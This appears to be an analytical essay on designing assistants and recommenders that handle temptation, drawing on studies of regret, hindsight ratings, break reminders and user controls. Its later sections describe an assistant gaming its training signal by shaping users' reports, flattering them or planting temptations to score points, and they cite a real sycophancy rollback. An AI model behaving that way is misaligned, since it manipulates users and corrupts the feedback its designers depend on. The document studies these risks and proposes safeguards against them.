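| Item | Pull | Change if resistance counts for nothing | Change if holding out is worth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dull advertisement | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mildly tempting video | 1 | +1 | −1 |
| More tempting video | 3 | +3 | +1 |
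| Video he would give in to | 8 | +6 | +6 |
| Friend's post, worth 30 one evening in five | 3 | −1.6 | −3.2 |

Without the valued-resistance term, hiding a video that Ben will never need removes strain and has no drawback. Hiding it therefore raises the score whenever its pull is above zero, and the assistant hides every such temptation, even the mildest. Only the lost-options term can keep an item visible, as it does for the friend's post.

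Adding a term for the benefit of resisting may not change the result, because the assistant leaves a temptation in place only when that benefit exceeds the strain. With a fixed benefit of 2, the assistant leaves mild temptations in place and removes strong ones, which is closer to what someone who wants practice might ask for. For Ben, the benefit is zero, so the assistant has to learn the benefit for each user.

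Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, designed a recommender with a simpler objective. In their model, every item has an enrichment, which is how much the user values it on reflection, and a temptation, which is how strongly it pulls him. The user picks the option with the highest weighted sum of the two, and his options include things he could do away from the platform. The recommender tries to maximise the enrichment he gets. Recommending the most enriching items doesn't achieve this, because people may not choose them. For example, one of the researchers ordered *Lawrence of Arabia* on DVD and returned it unwatched four months later.

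The best recommendation therefore depends on what else the user might do. For a student who should be preparing for an exam, the recommender offers something dull or nothing at all. For someone who would otherwise gamble online, it offers a popular science programme that is tempting enough to compete with gambling.

This objective has no term for strain. Hiding the video with a pull of 8 gains 6, but hiding the one with a pull of 3 gains nothing, because Ben works whether or not it is hidden. Anwar and colleagues remark that tempting content can create desires that are unsatisfying to leave unmet, but their formula includes only the harm from acting on those desires.

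In simulations with 1,000 artificial users, Anwar and colleagues' recommender produced more enrichment than ones based on clicks or ratings. It also did better in a simulation based on real film ratings from MovieLens. That data didn't record which films people had passed over, so the researchers simulated the clicks and used their own model to estimate how tempting each film was. The test conditions therefore matched the recommender's assumptions.

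### Settings and overrides

To use the four-term objective, the assistant needs signals that measure the terms. The next table shows what five candidate signals would record on an evening when the video is in the feed and nobody opens it. As before, Ana feels no pull from the video.

| Signal | Ana | Ben | Clara | Dan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting chosen that afternoon | Either | Hide | Show | Show |
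| Override after a delay | None | None | None | None |
| Regret about watching | None | None | None | None |
| Reported effort of resisting | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| What the user would give up | Nothing | 3 to remove it | 1.5 to keep it | 1.5 to keep it |

A setting that users choose when calm comes closest to a considered preference, but few people choose one. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, report on a workshop whose 18 participants included people from seven large platforms. At most of these platforms, no more than a few percent of users used any ranking control other than following accounts. Meta found that only 0.72% of people hid like counts on posts when they had to turn that setting on, but 35% left them hidden when that was the default. An assistant that treated an untouched setting as a choice would conclude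 that people in the first group wanted to see like counts and people in the second wanted them hidden.

A recommender can learn from the settings that people do use. In 2022, Facebook trained a model to predict which posts people would dismiss with the small X in the corner, and used the predictions to rank posts. People's ratings of whether posts were worth their time rose by 3.3%, and inflammatory viral content became 8–10% less common. One platform increased the use of its controls as much as tenfold by making them more prominent. Some controls have also become more detailed. In December 2025, Instagram began letting people see and edit the topics its recommender had inferred for their short-video feeds.

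An override after a delay shows that a user still wants something after waiting for it. Overrides don't measure Ben's strain, because he never tries to open the video. Training an assistant on them is also risky. If the assistant were rewarded when users rarely overrode its delays, it could lengthen the delays until they became hard blocks. If it treated every override as a sign that the delay was a mistake, it would stop delaying for the people with the strongest cravings.

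Time2Stop (Orzikulova, Yan and colleagues, 2024) is an Android app that uses data such as location, time of day and recent phone use to learn when each person is overusing an app. When it predicts overuse, it shows a screen that makes the user type twelve random digits to continue and asks whether she agrees with the statement "I think I shouldn't use [app name] now". Each night, the system retrains her model on her answers, giving more weight to recent ones.

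In an eight-week field experiment with 71 people, Orzikulova and colleagues varied the version of Time2Stop that participants used from day to day. Participants judged the interruptions correct at least 32.8% more often, in relative terms, when the model kept learning from their answers than when it didn't. Time2Stop also reduced visits to the apps by 7.0–8.9%. But participants judged the interruptions while trying to use an app, when their judgement may be least reliable. Someone with a strong craving can click "disagree" every night and train the system to stop interrupting her. An assistant could ask her again the next afternoon to check whether she still disagreed.

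### Regret, hindsight and return visits

Regret is a better guide than time spent to whether an evening went badly. *Before You Scroll Again* reports a week-long study in which 21 people, mostly students, rated 1,445 social media sessions. The gap between how long they meant to spend and how long they felt they had spent predicted regret about twice as strongly as session length did. When the researchers considered both together, length mattered much less. However, people reported the gap and the regret in the same short survey, so a bad mood could have affected both answers.

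The researchers also tried to predict, before a session began, whether a person would regret it more than usual. When the model had data from the person's other sessions, it ranked a more regretted session above a less regretted one about 73% of the time using phone data alone, and 74% with smartwatch data added. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. For a new person, the figures were only 54% and 56%.

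Even the 73% is probably an overestimate. The researchers split each person's sessions at random, so the model could be trained and tested on sessions from the same day. One of its strongest predictors was the previous day's screen time, which is the same for every session in a day. The model may have partly learned which days were bad, and an assistant working in real time wouldn't have that information yet.

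Predictions of regret also become harder to check once the assistant acts on them. If it hides the video, Ben doesn't watch it, and the assistant never learns whether he would have regretted or enjoyed it. The assistant could occasionally leave such a video in the feed to find out, but Ben might then have to resist it. Anwar and colleagues point out that gathering data this way can do more harm than recommender designers have assumed.

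Asking later can make ratings more accurate. Companies train chat assistants partly on how people rate their answers, usually straight after a conversation. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, found that training on immediate ratings can reward misleading advice. They trained shopping assistants on ratings from a language model that played the customer. When the simulated customer rated each conversation straight away, its satisfaction ratings rose during training while the real value of its purchases fell. Both rose when it saw a simulation of what happened after the purchase before giving its rating.

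The researchers then tested the trained assistants on 200 people. Each participant had a requirement, such as 8K resolution for a television, and had to ask the assistant which products met it.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings in hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the chat (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating once people knew the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
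| Real value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on wanting to return the item | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings hardly distinguished the two assistants. For Ben, the equivalent would be to rate his evening the next morning, when he knows how much of the essay he wrote. But whether a television has 8K resolution is a matter of fact, while people can reasonably disagree about whether an evening of videos was a mistake. A rating made in hindsight may also fail to reflect strain. If Ben has his essay by morning and remembers his craving poorly, he may give a high rating to an assistant that left him to struggle for three hours.

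Five of the seven platforms at Cunningham and colleagues' workshop already ranked content partly by predicting how people would answer questions about particular posts, such as whether a post was worth their time. One platform reported that its predictions typically correlated with the real answers at about 0.2, so they accounted for only about 4% of the variation. Overall satisfaction was even harder to use. A major change to Facebook's ranking in 2018 raised the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction by only 0.5%.

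A recommender could use return visits to infer what its user values, without surveying her. In *System-2 Recommenders*, Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024) assume that a visit can lead to later ones in two ways. The pull of the content makes the user more likely to return soon, but this effect fades quickly, while the value she got from the visit has a lasting effect. Their method separates the two by how long the effect of past content persists, so that a recommender can favour content with lasting value. They tested it on artificial data.

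Some evidence from real platforms fits the idea that the benefits of quality take time to appear. Cunningham and colleagues describe an experiment in which Facebook gave a random group of users a feed without some of the rules that pushed down clickbait and similar posts. Those users were more active than others after a month but less active after two years.

People may also keep returning to an app out of habit, even if they don't value it. Allcott and colleagues found that past use of an app increases later use. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, people return as long as a visit is worth anything to them. And if the assistant helps Ben spend fewer evenings on the video app, a score based on his returns to that app would fall even though the assistant had succeeded.

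### Effort and the wish to be spared

Cunningham and colleagues list survey questions about posts people saw, not posts they struggled to ignore. The assistant could ask Ben the next day whether anything had been hard to resist. His answer would distinguish him from Ana, whose log looks the same. But Clara would report the same effort as Ben, so the assistant would also have to ask whether the user was glad of the chance to resist. Frequent questions might also remind people of temptations they had forgotten, and people might use ratings such as "very hard" differently.

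A user's willingness to have an option removed combines all four terms. Clara and Dan would each give up 1.5 to keep the video, so a user's reason for wanting it can't be inferred from the amount. But the decision to hide the video depends only on whether the user would, on balance, rather keep it. Clara and Dan both would, so the assistant should leave it in place for them.

The reasons matter when the assistant has a third choice, such as saving the video for the next afternoon, which might suit Dan but not Clara. The answer also depends on how well the user predicts her own behaviour, since someone who wrongly expects to ignore the video will see little reason to have it hidden. The assistant could show her how often she had opened similar videos while studying, then ask again.

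### Break reminders

Chat assistants can hold people's attention too, and some now interrupt long sessions. In August 2025, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would suggest breaks during long sessions, with a button to keep chatting. The announcement included no figures on how people responded. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires operators of companion chatbots to remind users they know are minors, at least every three hours, to take a break.

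A reminder based only on time works the same way whether the user spent three hours working on an essay or putting it off. *Before You Scroll Again* calls for tools that respond to what people intended before a social media session, not just to how long it lasts. A chat assistant could apply the same idea by asking what the user came to do and reminding her when the conversation drifts from it. A badly timed reminder can also backfire. One participant in the social media study described continuing to scroll after seeing a blocker, when boredom would otherwise have ended the session.

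The company's goal affects which breaks its software suggests. In *Learning to Take a Break*, Saig and Rosenfeld propose learning when to prompt each user to take a break, in order to increase long-term engagement. *Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022) describes a model in which people's interest declines during long use, so a well-timed break can keep them from leaving for good. This helps users who would otherwise burn out. But it gives the company no reason to suggest a break to someone who would keep coming back anyway, even if she wished she used the app less.

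In the same announcement, OpenAI said it cared more about whether people did what they came for than about how long they spent, and that it also looked at whether they returned daily, weekly or monthly. These two measures can conflict. If the assistant teaches Ben to plan his own essays, he gets what he came for but has less reason to return.

### Shaping the answers

An assistant that learns from Ben's reports could learn to get better reports without making his evenings any better. If its score depends on the gap between intended and actual use, it could suggest at seven o'clock that he plan on an hour of videos, so that there would be no gap even if he watched for the full hour. It could also ask for ratings only after evenings that had gone well, or word the question favourably. Nobody has to program these tricks, because training strengthens whatever behaviour raises the score.

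Time2Stop shows how easily a system can influence the answers it learns from. On some days, its screen listed the main reasons for predicting overuse, such as the user's location or recent app use. Participants judged its interruptions correct 53.8% more often when they saw the reasons, although the model was the same, and the system then trained on those answers. The reasons may have helped participants notice that they were overusing the app, or they may only have made the prediction seem more convincing.

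A similar problem affected ChatGPT in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update within days of releasing it because it flattered users too much. The company later explained that it had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had weakened the signal that limited flattery.

Liang and colleagues' method reduces this risk by basing ratings on a simulation of what happens after a purchase. The simulation doesn't use what the assistant told the customer, so a false promise can't make the outcome look better. For Ben, the outcomes could include how much he wrote and when he went to bed. The designers could also fix the wording and timing of the questions in advance, and switch the assistant off on random evenings for comparison. These measures wouldn't help if, over several months, the assistant changed what Ben considered a good evening.

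### Supplying temptations to resist

The valued-resistance term creates a different problem. Suppose the assistant gains 2 points each time its user resists a temptation, and it shows Clara ten mild videos, each with a pull of 1. In Gul and Pesendorfer's formula, only the strongest temptation causes strain, so her strain is 1. If she resists all ten, the assistant scores 10 − 1 + 20 = 29, compared with 10 for an evening in which she works undisturbed, so it would be interrupting her to raise its own score.

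Limiting the reward to one success per evening doesn't solve the problem, since a single mild video still produces a score of 11. The designers could instead give credit only for temptations that would have reached her without the assistant, such as a notification from a friend. This rule is harder to apply to a feed, because the company that ranks it decides what would have reached her. A company paid for engagement could also excuse leaving tempting videos in the feed by calling them practice.

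A safer approach is to remove valued resistance from the score and treat it as a rule the user controls. Clara could tell the assistant to leave mild temptations in place, and it would have to comply, but its score would not rise when she resisted them, and it could not add any of its own. Since the assistant could not use the score to detect when the practice had stopped doing her good, it would have to ask her again from time to time, on an afternoon when she wasn't studying.
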